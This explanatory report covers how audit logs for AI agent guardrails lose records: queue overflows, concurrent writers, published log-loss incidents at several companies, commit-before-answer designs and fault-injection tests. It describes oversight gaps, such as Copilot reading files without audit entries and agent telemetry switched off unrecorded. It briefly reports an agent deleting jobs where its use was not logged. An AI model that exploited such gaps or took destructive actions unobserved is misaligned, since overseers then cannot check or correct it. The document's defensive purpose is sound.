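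Records can also be lost without a full queue or a crash, when several programs write to the same file. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a control layer that checks an agent's actions before they run and appends each verdict, execution, receipt and close-out to a single file, one record per line. Everything ran on one Windows 11 machine. In the main benchmark, which handled actions one after another, the three most complete versions of the system recorded every step.

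Jing then had several writers add to the file at the same time. The file lost 9.66% of records with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. There were also 12 torn lines, records with only part of their text intact. This kind of loss often happens when two programs find the same end of the file and one overwrites what the other wrote. The software that read the file silently skipped malformed lines, so the operator would have needed a separate check to notice them.

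The fix was to let only one writer use the file at a time, write each record in a single operation and flush it to disk. Losses then fell to zero in five runs each with one, two, four and eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

These percentages come from one program on one machine, and the main article doesn't report how many records each run had or how fast the writers worked. Agents that write a few hundred records a day would collide far less often. Still, Jing's sequential benchmark detected no problem in a log that lost almost a tenth of its records with two writers.

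### How a short stall biases an audit

Suppose that a guardrail service checks tool calls for many agents and sends 500 records a second through an OpenTelemetry queue with the default limit of 2,048. The collector stops responding for 30 seconds. The queue is empty at the start and fills in 4.1 seconds. Over the whole stall the service produces 15,000 records, the queue holds 2,048 of them, and the library drops the other 12,952. (A batch already on its way when the stall began could change this by a few hundred.)

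The service produces 1.8 million records in that hour, so the loss is 0.7% of the hour's records but 86% of those from the stall. An operator could correctly report "99.3% of records delivered" even though the log has no records for almost 26 seconds. If the library rejects new records when the queue is full, the log keeps records from the first four seconds of the stall. If it drops the oldest records instead, the log keeps those from the last four seconds, and an investigator loses the start of the incident.

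The loss matters more if the guardrail makes more mistakes during the stall. This is plausible because the same network fault could cut the guardrail off from the cache that holds its running counts, and Shaw's system skipped some rules without that cache. Suppose the guardrail wrongly allows one call in 1,000 normally and one in ten during the stall, and that the surviving records from the stall are typical of that period.

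| | In reality | In the log |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the hour | 1,800,000 | 1,787,048 |
| Decisions during the stall | 15,000 | 2,048 |
| Wrong decisions outside the stall | 1,785 | 1,785 |
| Wrong decisions during the stall | 1,500 | About 205 |
| Overall error rate | 0.18% | 0.11% |

The log has lost 0.7% of the decisions but 39% of the mistakes. If the library had instead dropped 0.7% of records at random throughout the hour, the error rate in the log would still be about 0.18%.

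An auditor who checks a random sample is unlikely to notice the gap. A sample of 1,000 from a complete log would include about eight decisions from the stall, with roughly a one in 4,000 chance of including none. A sample of the same size from the log with the gap would include about one on average, and nearly a third of such samples would include none. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise, but the estimate would converge on 0.11% because the log doesn't contain the missing decisions.

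With a reliable count of dropped records, the auditor could at least work out how wrong the estimate might be. If none of the 12,952 missing decisions was a mistake, the true error rate is 0.11%, and if all of them were, it is 0.83%. That is a wide range, but without the count the auditor has no reason to doubt the lower figure.

A bigger queue would lose fewer records but might still overflow. With room for 8,192 records, the queue would fill in about 16 seconds and the library would still drop 6,808. Covering the whole stall would require room for 15,000 records, and even that would be too little if the next stall lasted ten minutes.

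### Why these defaults suit debugging

A queue in memory needs a size limit, because a library that ran without one inside thousands of different products would eventually crash some of them. If records average 2 KB, a queue of 2,048 takes up about 4 MB, which hardly matters on a modern server. If each record includes a 100 KB prompt, the same queue needs about 200 MB, and a queue holding ten minutes of records at 500 a second would need 30 GB.

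Waiting for space can also cause harm, because if a shop's checkout waits for the log server, an outage of that server stops sales. When some records are lost instead, an engineer investigating the stall can still use the 2,048 that remain, and rarely needs customers' prompts to find a slow database query.

Styra's *Decision Logs Configuration* describes a different trade-off in a commercial version of Open Policy Agent. This version also keeps decisions in memory by default, but once about 500 MB have built up, it applies backpressure, slowing down whatever is producing the records instead of dropping them. Operators can also choose a buffer on disk or no buffer at all. A short delay may be acceptable for a refund agent but may not be for a system that has to respond within milliseconds.

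Advice on agent logging doesn't always address delivery. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends keeping debug logs for 7 to 14 days and compliance logs for one to seven years, with the compliance logs in storage that nobody can alter. It also recommends recording every agent decision. Its implementation steps cover log format, retention, redaction, storage and search queries, but none of them checks that records arrive. An operator could follow all of this advice and still send compliance records through a queue that drops them when full.

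## What past log losses show

Several companies that run very large logging systems have lost records in ways like these, and some have published postmortems (written accounts of an incident and its causes). Most of these postmortems cover ordinary traffic and security logs. There are fewer public accounts of lost AI records, and they often come from outsiders.

### Records lost on the way to the store

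Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies and sends them logs of it, which they use for purposes such as compliance and accounting. On 14 November 2024, it lost about 55% of those logs over roughly 3.5 hours. Cloudflare (2024) traced the loss to a change intended to support a new type of log. A bug gave the program that forwards logs a blank configuration, as if no customer had asked for any. Engineers noticed and reverted the change in under five minutes.

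By then a failsafe had taken over. When the forwarder had no usable configuration, it sent logs for every customer, because its designers preferred too many logs to none. That was a reasonable choice when Cloudflare had fewer customers. In 2024 it gave the next system, which keeps a separate buffer for each customer's logs, about 40 times its usual number of buffers. The system became so overloaded that engineers had to reset and restart it completely. They had built in protection against a surge of buffers, but nobody had configured it, and nobody had regularly tested whether the wider system could cope with the failsafe.

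Cloudflare gives no total for the lost records. It normally sends customers about 4.5 trillion records a day, which is about 656 billion in 3.5 hours if the flow is even. Losing 55% of those would mean losing about 360 billion, though this estimate is rough because traffic varies over the day. On the same assumption, Cloudflare lost 8% of that day's logs but only 0.3% of the month's.

The live status notice, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Cloudflare* (2024), described "delays" in processing logs. A customer who relied on it might have waited for records that would never arrive. In its postmortem 12 days later, Cloudflare promised to add alerts for these misconfigurations and to run regular overload tests alongside its existing tests for the loss of a data centre.

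Two months earlier, Microsoft had lost logs that were already on disk. The fault was in the monitoring programs that collect logs on its servers. (Microsoft calls them agents, but they are not AI agents.) According to the company's review, quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month*, a change to the log collection service exposed an unrelated bug. If the service signaled a monitoring program to switch its upload address several times in quick succession during an upload, the part of the program that sends records could lock up.

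The program kept collecting records and saving them to a cache on disk, and a restart would clear the fault and upload whatever the cache held. But the cache had a size limit, and once it was full the program overwrote the oldest records. A server that restarted early may therefore have lost nothing, and the risk was greatest for servers that ran for weeks without a restart.

Press reports disagree about the dates. Business Insider, which broke the story, gave 2 to 19 September 2024, while other outlets gave 2 September to 3 October. The service-by-service list in Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* (2024) mostly resolves this. The bug began at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September, Microsoft detected it on 5 September, and by 19 September it had a workaround, restarting the monitoring programs or their servers. Microsoft's Entra sign-in service and two security and monitoring products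 had gaps in their logs from 5 September to 3 October. Five other services had shorter gaps, the last starting on 14 September. The delay between the bug and the first gaps fits with the caches taking days to fill.

So Microsoft seems to have found the fault at about the time the fault began destroying records, and still lost some records for another four weeks. The services kept running during that time, according to the review quoted in CSO Online's *Microsoft fails to collect critical security logs, exposing customers to risks* (2024). Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it had rolled back a change and informed all affected customers, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of at least two companies with missing logs that had received no notice. Both accounts could be true, since only a customer's top administrators and designated privacy readers could open the notice in Microsoft's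 message centre. cloudscout.one's *Multiple Services* (2024) dates that notice to 3 October.

### Records that the system never produced

OpenAI keeps an audit log for customers of its API platform, which developers use to access its models. The log covers administrative actions, such as creating an access key or adding a user, but not what the models do. In November 2025, engineers split a large internal service into smaller ones and failed to set a variable that one of the new services needed to publish audit events. That service dropped those events until 19 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) gives no exact start date, so the gap could have lasted anywhere from 81 to 110 days.

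A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring of the audit log, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of events. A customer finally reported the problem. Engineers found the fault using error messages about the failed writes in the system's own logs, but those messages had not triggered an alert. They deployed a fix less than two and a half hours after opening the incident.

Recovering the missing events was harder. OpenAI tried to rebuild them from its databases, but neither its cloud provider nor its own systems had a full history of changes. The databases could show that a key existed but not who had created it, because OpenAI had stored the user, network address and session behind each action only in the audit log. For six types of update, it could reconstruct only the latest change to each item. If someone raised a project's rate limit on Monday and restored it on Friday,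 the rebuilt log would show only Friday's change.

OpenAI has since made errors in publishing events visible to its monitoring and added alerts for unexpected drops in each type of event. It is also adding a second source by recording in the database itself who made each change. This second source seems the most useful step for an auditor because it could help fill a future gap in the logs, while faster alerts would only shorten the gap.

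Anthropic uses classifiers, models that sort text into categories, to block help with making biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not protect the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A flag meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no flagged exchange reached a reviewer. About 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges with these safeguards off.

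Operators often run a new guardrail in a mode that records its verdicts without enforcing them. If logging had stayed on, that mode would have given Anthropic a list of suspicious exchanges. Because one flag controlled both enforcement and logging, the company lost the protection along with the evidence that the protection was missing.

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it repeated the check by having Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. A handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could be used for harmful or legitimate purposes.

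This is fairly reassuring, but it depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed, and The Next Web doesn't mention any check of the transcripts Sonnet 5 didn't flag. The scan also can't show what the original classifiers would have decided at the time. An operator that deletes conversations after 30 days could have rescanned only the last of the eleven months.

Anthropic later corrected its February 2026 risk report, which had not considered these platforms, and raised its rating of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low".

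A log can also miss some of an AI system's actions while recording the rest normally. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, normally leaves an audit entry when it reads a file for a user, but for some requests it supplied a file's contents without properly recording the access. Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed this on 4 July 2025, when the audit entries he was trying to produce for a product test did not always appear. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he warns that people could trigger the gap by accident as well as on purpose. He adds that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

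Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it on 17 August 2025. It told Korman that it would neither notify customers nor issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw, because the fix would reach everyone automatically. Korman concedes that withholding the CVE was consistent with Microsoft's policy, but he objects to the silence. His objection seems right for an audit log in particular. Customers had nothing to install, but the fix did not restore the missing entries, and a hospital that had used the log to establish who opened a patient's file would have had reason to look again. (The AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* presents all of this as allegation, and Korman's account is the main source for it.)

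Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a related gap in Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. Researchers at Datadog, a monitoring company, created an agent, carried out administrative actions that Microsoft's documentation lists as logged, and searched for the entries 24 hours later. Four types of action had left no entries. One was turning off an agent's telemetry, which includes its conversation log. An insider could therefore have stopped the recording of an agent's conversations without leaving any record of the change.

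Datadog reported the problem on 2 September 2025 and confirmed in October that all four types were appearing. In November, two of them were missing again. By March 2026, Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem, but Datadog still found that the two types appeared inconsistently. An auditor who tested the log in October and relied on the result in December would have wrongly assumed that all four types were still appearing.

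### Evidence that expired

In other cases the log recorded events correctly, but the operator deleted the records before investigators needed them. In May and June 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department. The group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that prove a user has signed in. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, investigated the intrusion, and its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes what the surviving records covered.

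Microsoft gave 15 May as the start of the intrusion. The Board heard that it might have begun earlier, because standard practice was to keep logs for only 30 days. The State Department first noticed something odd on 15 June, 31 days after Microsoft's date, so the date may partly reflect the age of the oldest available logs. The group set up its first known infrastructure for the attack at about the same time, which gives the date some other support, but an intrusion that began in April could have left much the same evidence.

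How the group got the key is even less clear. Microsoft examined 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it published the one it considered most probable, that the attackers had found the key in a crash dump, a file of memory contents saved when a system fails. It had no logs showing that a crash dump had contained the key or that the key had been taken in one. By November it had told the Board that its published account was inaccurate, and it corrected the account in March 2024.

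The State Department discovered the intrusion with a custom alert on a log of mailbox access. Only customers with a premium licence had that log, so others could not have set up the same alert. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide a minimum standard of audit logging at no extra charge. CSO Online reports that Microsoft began extending its enhanced logging to standard customers in February 2024.

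Late disclosure can do the same damage as short retention. From 17 February to 17 November 2025, a coding error kept some Entra sign-in events out of Defender for Cloud Apps, a Microsoft product that companies use to spot suspicious logins, though the original events remained in Entra. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) reports that Microsoft deployed a fix on 30 November but did not tell customers about the problem until 16 March 2026. By then, a customer that kept its own logs for six months would have deleted the records from about seven of the nine affected months.

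Microsoft's notice said customers didn't need to take any further action. Office 365 for IT Pros disagrees and advises customers to review any investigation that relied on Defender's sign-in data from that period. Even a complete copy in Entra can't repair all of the harm. It can show that a suspicious login took place, but an alert due in March 2025 is of little use a year later.

### Comparing the incidents

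| Incident | Trigger | Hidden fault | Length of gap | Who noticed | Lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare logs, 2024 | Blank configuration | Overload protection never configured | About 3.5 hours | Cloudflare, within minutes | About 55% of logs sent to customers |
| Microsoft service logs, 2024 | Change to log collection | Upload bug and a limited disk cache | Up to four weeks per service | Microsoft, after about three days | Records the cache overwrote |
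| OpenAI audit log, 2025–26 | Split of a service | Missing setting and disrupted monitoring | 81 to 110 days | A customer | Who made each change, and some earlier changes |
| Anthropic guardrail log, 2025–26 | Internal flag in use on live platforms | The flag also turned off logging | About 11 months | Not reported | The guardrail's original verdicts |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, until August 2025 | Certain requests | Access without a proper audit entry | Perhaps a year or more | Outside researchers | Unknown |
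| Storm-0558, 2023 | Theft of a signing key | 30-day retention | Everything older than the limit | A customer | Possibly the start of the intrusion |

These losses only partly fit a single pattern, in which the product keeps running well while its log fails unnoticed, an untested safeguard doesn't work, and somebody finds out months later.

As far as the accounts show, the product kept running in each of the logging failures. Lovable (2026), a platform for building apps with AI, also reported that customers' projects were unaffected in a February 2026 incident, although some logs from a three-hour period might be unavailable. Such accounts probably overstate how often products keep running when logging fails, since a company whose product and log both fail will write mainly about the outage. They still show that a working product can't be taken as evidence that its log is working.

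Microsoft's 2024 incident affected billing for one service, which signs software for customers. Because records were missing, Microsoft charged those customers too little. Few oversight logs are tied to revenue in this way, so a guardrail's log could lose a tenth of its verdicts without changing anyone's bill.

Unconfigured or untested safeguards clearly explain only Cloudflare's log loss, according to its postmortem. OpenAI had monitoring, but another fault had disrupted it, and the check that would have helped most did not exist. Microsoft's disk cache worked as designed but was too small for the length of the failure, so it could have passed a test of whether it saved and uploaded records correctly. Nobody has described a safeguard that should have caught the Copilot gap.

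Most of the losses were discovered late. Cloudflare was an exception, because its engineers saw the original mistake almost at once and the loss lasted hours only because recovery was slow. Its failure was also the most dramatic, whereas the gaps that lasted for months affected one service's events, one group of users or certain kinds of request while the rest of the log filled up normally. This suggests that partial losses take longer to find than total ones, though a handful of incidents can't prove it. People might well notice if a refund agent's log lost every record for an hour, but they might not notice if it lost only the records of foreign-currency refunds and those were 2% of the total.

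More consistently, the losses followed a recent change. Adding a new type of log at Cloudflare, repairing log collection at Microsoft and splitting a service at OpenAI each started a loss, and Microsoft traced the Defender gap to code introduced on the day it began. Microsoft also attributed a 40-day gap in Entra's logs to a configuration change, according to a notice reposted in Graphisoft's *Microsoft Incident* (2024). During that gap, which ended five weeks before the September bug, the logs lacked the final error result of some sign-in attempts. An auditor using Entra's sign-in data between June 2024 and November 2025 would therefore have had to consider three gaps, each with a different cause. An operator that tested its logging only once, at launch, would not have caught any of these losses.

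Outsiders found several of the gaps. Korman and Datadog found theirs because each had performed an action that should have left a log entry and then looked for it. Neither needed access to Microsoft's internal systems.

### Losses that nobody reports

These incidents can't show how often logs lose records, because a loss that nobody notices produces no postmortem. The published durations are probably misleading for the same reason, since the list leaves out undiscovered gaps that are still open, some of which may already have lasted longer than any listed here. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion about itself in its August 2026 risk report, which, as quoted by The Next Web, says the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

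Anthropic's monitoring does not cover all use of agents. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an incident in which an agent deleted jobs while working for an employee whose AI use was not logged. According to rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in a setting that the monitoring sampled at 0.2%.

Companies also decide what to publish. Microsoft did not plan to disclose the Copilot gap, which became public because Korman wrote about it. Counting incidents is therefore a poor way to compare operators. Microsoft appears here more often than anyone else, but it has many customers, some of whom test its logs, and US officials have examined its logging closely. A small company that has never reported a lost record may have an excellent log, or it may never have checked for losses.

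A postmortem also cannot establish what the missing records contained. Microsoft said that its 2024 loss was "not related to any security compromise", and Business Insider reported no evidence of cyberattacks stemming from it. Microsoft's statement is about the cause of the loss, which a bug fully explains. It does not rule out that someone broke into a customer's account during those weeks for unrelated reasons. The lack of evidence of an attack is weak reassurance, because the lost records include sign-in records that might have provided such evidence.

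## Storing the record before the decision takes effect

A product can run for months while its log loses records, because nothing the product does depends on the log. An operator can change this with a rule that Shaw calls "no decision without a record". The decision point first stores its record durably and only then answers the agent. If it can't store the record, it returns an error and no decision. The refund agent therefore never receives an "allow" whose record a crash could still erase. (What the agent should do after an error is a separate choice.)

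### Why the order matters

Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, bases the rule on the order of three events: the system returns the decision to its caller, the operating system receives the record, and the record reaches storage that survives a crash. If the system returns the decision first, the agent can act while the only record is in memory, and a crash during that interval destroys the record. A faster logger shortens the interval but can't remove it, so a system that returns decisions before storing the records can't guarantee that the records will survive a crash.

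Beshane adds that queues, background tasks and cryptographic proofs don't remove the need to store the record first. A hash of a record that exists only in memory disappears along with the record. Beshane bases this on experience with an earlier design for the same system, RuntimeGuard-AI. That design produced its proofs in the background, and its released prototype didn't reproduce the published performance figures. The rebuilt version returns a signed receipt with each decision, showing whether the record was in durable storage at that moment. A client that keeps the receipt can later challenge the operator to produce the record.

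Storing the record first can still leave an "allow" in the log that the agent never received, while storing it afterwards can leave a payment with no record. No ordering avoids both problems, but the first is easier for an auditor to deal with, because the auditor can ask the payment company about the logged decision. The auditor would have no reason to ask about a payment that is missing from the log.

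The rule covers only the record of the decision, so a crash can still destroy the later record of the outcome. If that happens, the durably stored "allow" still identifies which payment to look up.

Shaw acknowledges that storing the record first is not new. Databases have stored transactions before confirming them for decades, several recent prototypes do the same for agents' decisions, and some current internet drafts require it. But some systems still use the opposite order. Shaw cites one company's language-model gateway, whose first audit queue ran in the background and silently lost data in production.

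### What "written" means

An operator has to know what its storage software means by "written" before relying on the rule. A "written" record can be in any of at least five places, and what it is safe from depends on which one.

| Where the record is | What has succeeded | Crash of the writing process | Power cut | Loss of the disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own buffer | The logging call | Lost | Lost | Lost |
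| The operating system's cache | An ordinary write | Survives | Lost | Lost |
| A cache in the drive or its controller | Transfer to the device | Survives | Lost, unless the cache has backup power | Lost |
| The drive's permanent storage | A flush | Survives | Survives | Lost |
| Permanent storage on two machines | A flush on both | Survives | Survives | Survives on the other machine |

On Linux and similar systems, a program requests a flush by calling fsync. The call tells the operating system to send a file's unwritten data to the drive, and returns when the drive reports that it has finished. The drive may report this while the data is still in a volatile cache, and a power cut can then erase the record even if all the software worked correctly. PostgreSQL's *Reliability* warns that many solid-state drives don't honour flush commands by default, and leaves it to the administrator to check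 the hardware.

Flushing is slow, so databases are designed to flush as little as possible. PostgreSQL uses write-ahead logging. Before it changes its tables, it appends a description of the change to a single recovery log and flushes only that. It can then report the commit and update the tables later. If it crashes in between, it rebuilds the missing changes from the log when it restarts.

A setting called synchronous_commit determines how long the database waits before it reports success. According to PostgreSQL's *Write Ahead Log*, the default value, "on", waits for a flush to disk on the main machine. If the operator has listed a second machine, known as a standby, as synchronous, "on" also waits for a flush there; otherwise it waits for only the main machine's disk. The value "remote_write" is weaker because it waits only until the standby has handed the record to its operating system,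 and a crash of that system could lose the standby's copy.

Any transaction can override the setting for itself, so one database can store debugging events quickly and refund decisions safely. An auditor who finds "on" in the server's configuration file therefore doesn't yet know how the guardrail's records were stored, because the guardrail's code may have overridden the setting.

The value "off" turns on asynchronous commit, the setting that allowed the refund record to be lost. By default, a background process flushes the recovery log about every 200 milliseconds. According to the documentation, a record can be at risk for at most three times that interval, or 600 milliseconds, but an overloaded machine might run the process late, so the risk could last longer. A shutdown in "immediate" mode can also lose records, because PostgreSQL treats it as equivalent to a crash.

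PostgreSQL's documentation advises against this setting for any program that will act in the outside world relying on a commit. For example, a bank would not use it to record a cash machine paying out money. The same passage lists event logging as a case that doesn't need such a strong guarantee. An engineer who thinks of the guardrail's log as event logging could therefore turn the setting on, although a refund agent is much more like the cash machine.

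### When the flush itself fails

A flush can also fail with an error, for instance because of a fault in the storage device. For about 20 years PostgreSQL responded by trying again, which could lose data. *Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?* (Rebello, Patel and colleagues, 2020) explains why. When a flush fails, many Linux file systems mark the unwritten data as written, so the second attempt has nothing left to write and reports success. PostgreSQL then treated its tables as safely on disk and deleted the part of the recovery log that held the only good copy.

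PostgreSQL had committed the affected records correctly, perhaps minutes earlier, and lost them while moving them to their permanent location. Because these were not the newest records, a similar loss in a hash-chained oversight log would probably leave a gap in the middle, which checking the chain would reveal as long as later records survived.

Rebello and colleagues made single writes fail on three Linux file systems, ext4, XFS and Btrfs. All three marked the data as written even though the writes had failed. The team then simulated this behavior beneath five widely used data stores, and none handled every case correctly. Even in its safest configuration, Redis didn't check whether the flush to disk had worked and reported success to its client regardless.

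Developers had started to fix the problem after it became public in 2018. When a flush fails, PostgreSQL now deliberately crashes and rebuilds its tables from the recovery log. Its developers also added this behaviour to five older versions. PostgreSQL's *Fsync Errors* lists similar changes in MySQL and MongoDB, along with better error reporting in Linux from version 4.13. Operators can still bring back the retries by turning on the data_sync_retry setting, which is off by default (PostgreSQL's *Error Handling*). According to the developers' note on the change, PostgreSQL already crashed when a flush of the recovery log failed, and some operating systems can still lose an error in narrow circumstances.

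Crashing and restarting isn't a complete remedy, according to Rebello and colleagues. After the restart, PostgreSQL may read a recovery log entry from the operating system's memory even though the copy on disk is bad, and so revive a transaction it had reported as failed. In an oversight log, that would be another record of a decision that nobody received. The result was worse with the ext4 mode that journals file contents, which reported the error one flush too late. By then PostgreSQL had already discarded the recovery log, so committed records could disappear.

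A developer on the OpenLDAP mailing list objects that the simulator produced failures that couldn't occur in practice, particularly for LMDB, one of the five data stores. This objection may well weaken the findings about transactions that come back after a reported failure, but it doesn't affect the original retry error, which PostgreSQL's developers accepted and fixed.

Programs that manage their own files can fail in more ways. In *All File Systems Are Not Created Equal*, Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues (2014) worked out which states a crash could leave on disk for 11 applications, and tested whether each application recovered. They found 60 weaknesses, 12 of which could lose data that should have been durable. Seven of the 11 applications fell short of the durability that users would probably expect, often because of directories. A directory stores the names of files, and flushing a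 new file doesn't necessarily flush its name, so the file and its contents can be missing after a power cut.

Agent logs that start a new file each day could easily have this flaw. If the program flushes every record but never the directory, a power cut just after midnight could remove the new file, and the log would appear to stop normally at the end of the previous day.

The team reported some of the problems to developers, who acted on five. Developers often dismissed others because they believed no current file system would expose them, but about half of the 60 weaknesses did appear on file systems then in use. PostgreSQL had one weakness, which its documentation already covered, and one mode of the database SQLite had none. These two results are a good argument for storing an oversight log in an established database instead of a home-made file format.

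But established databases still have such bugs. *Fawkes* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports 48 previously unknown durability bugs in eight popular databases. Developers had fixed 16 of them by publication. In *When Amnesia Strikes*, Ramos, Azevedo and colleagues built LazyFS, a file system that can discard everything a program hasn't flushed to disk, as a power cut would. They tested seven systems with it, including PostgreSQL and Redis, and found eight new bugs. MongoDB's developers have since added LazyFS to their own crash tests, according to MongoDB's *Extend WT fault injection testing to support LazyFS*.

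### A decision point that commits before it answers

Shaw tested whether the rule holds in a system called Oathpost when the systems around a decision point fail. Oathpost checks each tool call in a fixed order. It reads the running counts from a cache, evaluates the policy in two separate engines that must agree, and checks permissions and emergency stops in PostgreSQL. It then appends the record to a hash chain and commits it. It builds the answer only after the commit returns, and a failure at any earlier step normally produces an error instead of a decision.

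Each customer has a separate chain. To add a record, the program locks the database row that holds the newest hash, so that two records can't take the same place in the chain. While holding the lock, it checks that the record isn't already there, computes the new hash, inserts the record, updates the row and commits.

In each run, a load generator sent 30 requests a second for 75 seconds and kept its own list of the answers. Faults began after 20 seconds and ended after 40, except for crashes of the decision point, which happened three times per run. Shaw tested 13 kinds of fault five times each and added five fault-free runs for comparison, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests. After each run, a checker matched the load generator's list with the chain by operation ID.

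| Fault | Kinds | Decisions returned | Errors | No answer | Recorded but unanswered | Answered late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11,139 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Database stopped or killed | 2 | 16,682 | 5,596 | 0 | 0 | 434 |
| Database frozen | 1 | 8,536 | 2,567 | 36 | 31 | 161 |
| Network to database cut | 2 | 17,047 | 5,143 | 88 | 47 | 371 |
| Database slow | 2 | 17,137 | 4,829 | 312 | 205 | 567 |
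| Storage full | 1 | 9,303 | 1,836 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision point killed | 1 | 9,555 | 352 | 1,232 | 4 | 833 |
| Policy engine killed or frozen | 2 | 16,716 | 5,562 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cache killed or frozen | 2 | 18,997 | 3,281 | 0 | 0 | 2,182 |
| Total | 13 | 125,112 | 29,166 | 1,668 | 287 | 4,548 |

The checker found all 125,112 returned decisions in the chain, each with the verdict the client had received. No request had two records, no record lacked a request, and every chain passed three separate integrity checks. As storage filled up, the system kept making decisions for a few seconds until no space was left, then returned only errors. After a fault ended, service usually resumed within a second, and within five seconds in the slowest runs.

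To test whether the checker could detect missing records, Shaw repeated the database crash with asynchronous commit. This time the checker found no record of 7 decisions that had been returned to clients, with at least one missing in each of five runs. The clients had received them between 2 milliseconds before and 75 milliseconds after the command that killed the database. Every chain still passed its checks, because the missing records were the newest.

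The seven losses occurred under a light load. At 30 requests a second, a 600-millisecond window puts at most about 18 decisions at risk per crash, and the average loss was 1.4. A busier system would probably lose more per crash.

### Decisions that arrived late or not at all

The faults also produced the opposite mismatch. In 287 cases the chain holds a decision for a request that never got an answer, mostly because the slow database finished storing the decision after the client had stopped waiting. In one further case the client received an error even though the database had committed an "allow" just as it crashed, because the connection broke before the decision point received confirmation.

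Late answers were much more common. Oathpost's client library waits two seconds for a decision, and 4,548 decisions, or 3.6% of those returned, took longer. The cache failures caused nearly half of these delays. The decision point can work without the cache for its less strict roles, but it waited up to a second for each cache operation before giving up.

Shaw ran a second experiment through the client library, with 20 runs and 17,810 calls, to see what an application would do with late answers. For roles set to refuse an action without a decision, no call ran without a recorded "allow". For roles that only observe, the library lets the action run if no answer arrives and writes a gap marker, a durable note that the action ran without a normal record.

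With the cache down, 65 calls ended up with both a decision record and a gap marker, because the library stopped waiting and wrote the marker while the decision point was still working on its record. Neither entry is false, but these calls account for almost two in five of the experiment's 168 gap markers. An auditor who counted markers to estimate how many actions were missing from the guardrail's records would get far too high a number. Matching markers to decision records by operation ID would correct the estimate.

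Shaw proposes two remedies but has tested neither. The client could send its deadline with the request, so that the decision point refuses the request once the deadline has passed, and the gap marker could refer to the decision that the client stopped waiting for.

### What the experiment doesn't cover

The experiment's most important limit is that Shaw killed the database process but never cut the power. When only the process dies, the operating system keeps running and can still write its cached data to disk. The seven lost decisions must therefore have been in the database's own memory. If PostgreSQL had passed each record to the operating system but never flushed it to disk, the records would still have survived every crash. The experiment supports committing the record before returning the answer, but it doesn't test whether the commit reached the disk.

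Killing a process is a weak test in other settings too. *Losing Data is Harder Than I Expected* (2025) reports difficulty making a PostgreSQL cluster lose data this way, even with the protection against such losses turned off. Tests that discard unflushed data simulate a power cut more closely. Jepsen's *NATS 2.12.1*, a study of a message system, used LazyFS to do this.

All of Shaw's components ran on one Windows laptop that was also in ordinary use, with no real network between them. Shaw tested the faults one at a time, and five repeats of each could easily miss a rare defect. The workload never made the guardrail block a call during a fault. Shaw built both the system and the checker, and showed that the checker can find missing decisions but did not show that it can find double records or broken chains. Anyone can recount the public raw results, but the archive doesn't include the chains,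 so nobody else can verify their hashes. A repeat by someone else, on separate machines and with power failures, would add more than further runs on the same laptop.

### What the wait costs

Beshane measured how much durable storage slowed the system on an Apple M4 Pro with four worker threads. The system handled 27,193 requests a second when it kept records in memory and about 242 when it forced each one to disk. Median latency rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds.

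Most of those 16 milliseconds are spent queueing, because the system writes one record at a time to keep the records in order. Each record takes about 4 milliseconds to write, and with four threads it also waits for three others. The median time per record was about 4 milliseconds with one thread, 16 with four and 32 with eight, while the total stayed near 243 records a second. Adding threads to such a system lengthens the queue but doesn't store records any faster.

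The flush matters much less in Shaw's system. A single chain accepted about 77 records a second however many threads wrote to it, so each record holds the lock for about 13 milliseconds (1,000 ÷ 77). Asynchronous commit raised the rate only to 96 a second, or about 10.4 milliseconds per record, so the flush accounts for roughly 2.5 milliseconds. Shaw estimates that four exchanges with the database, at 1.11 milliseconds each, take another 4.5 milliseconds, and attributes the remaining 6 mainly to computing the hash and preparing the record, though nobody timed that part separately.

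Durability made Beshane's system about 112 times slower but reduced the speed of Shaw's by only a fifth. Without the flush, Beshane's software needs less than 0.04 milliseconds per record, so the flush accounts for most of the time when durability is on. Shaw's needs more than 10 milliseconds per record even without the flush, so the flush adds proportionally little. An operator with a design like Shaw's would gain little speed by turning durability off.

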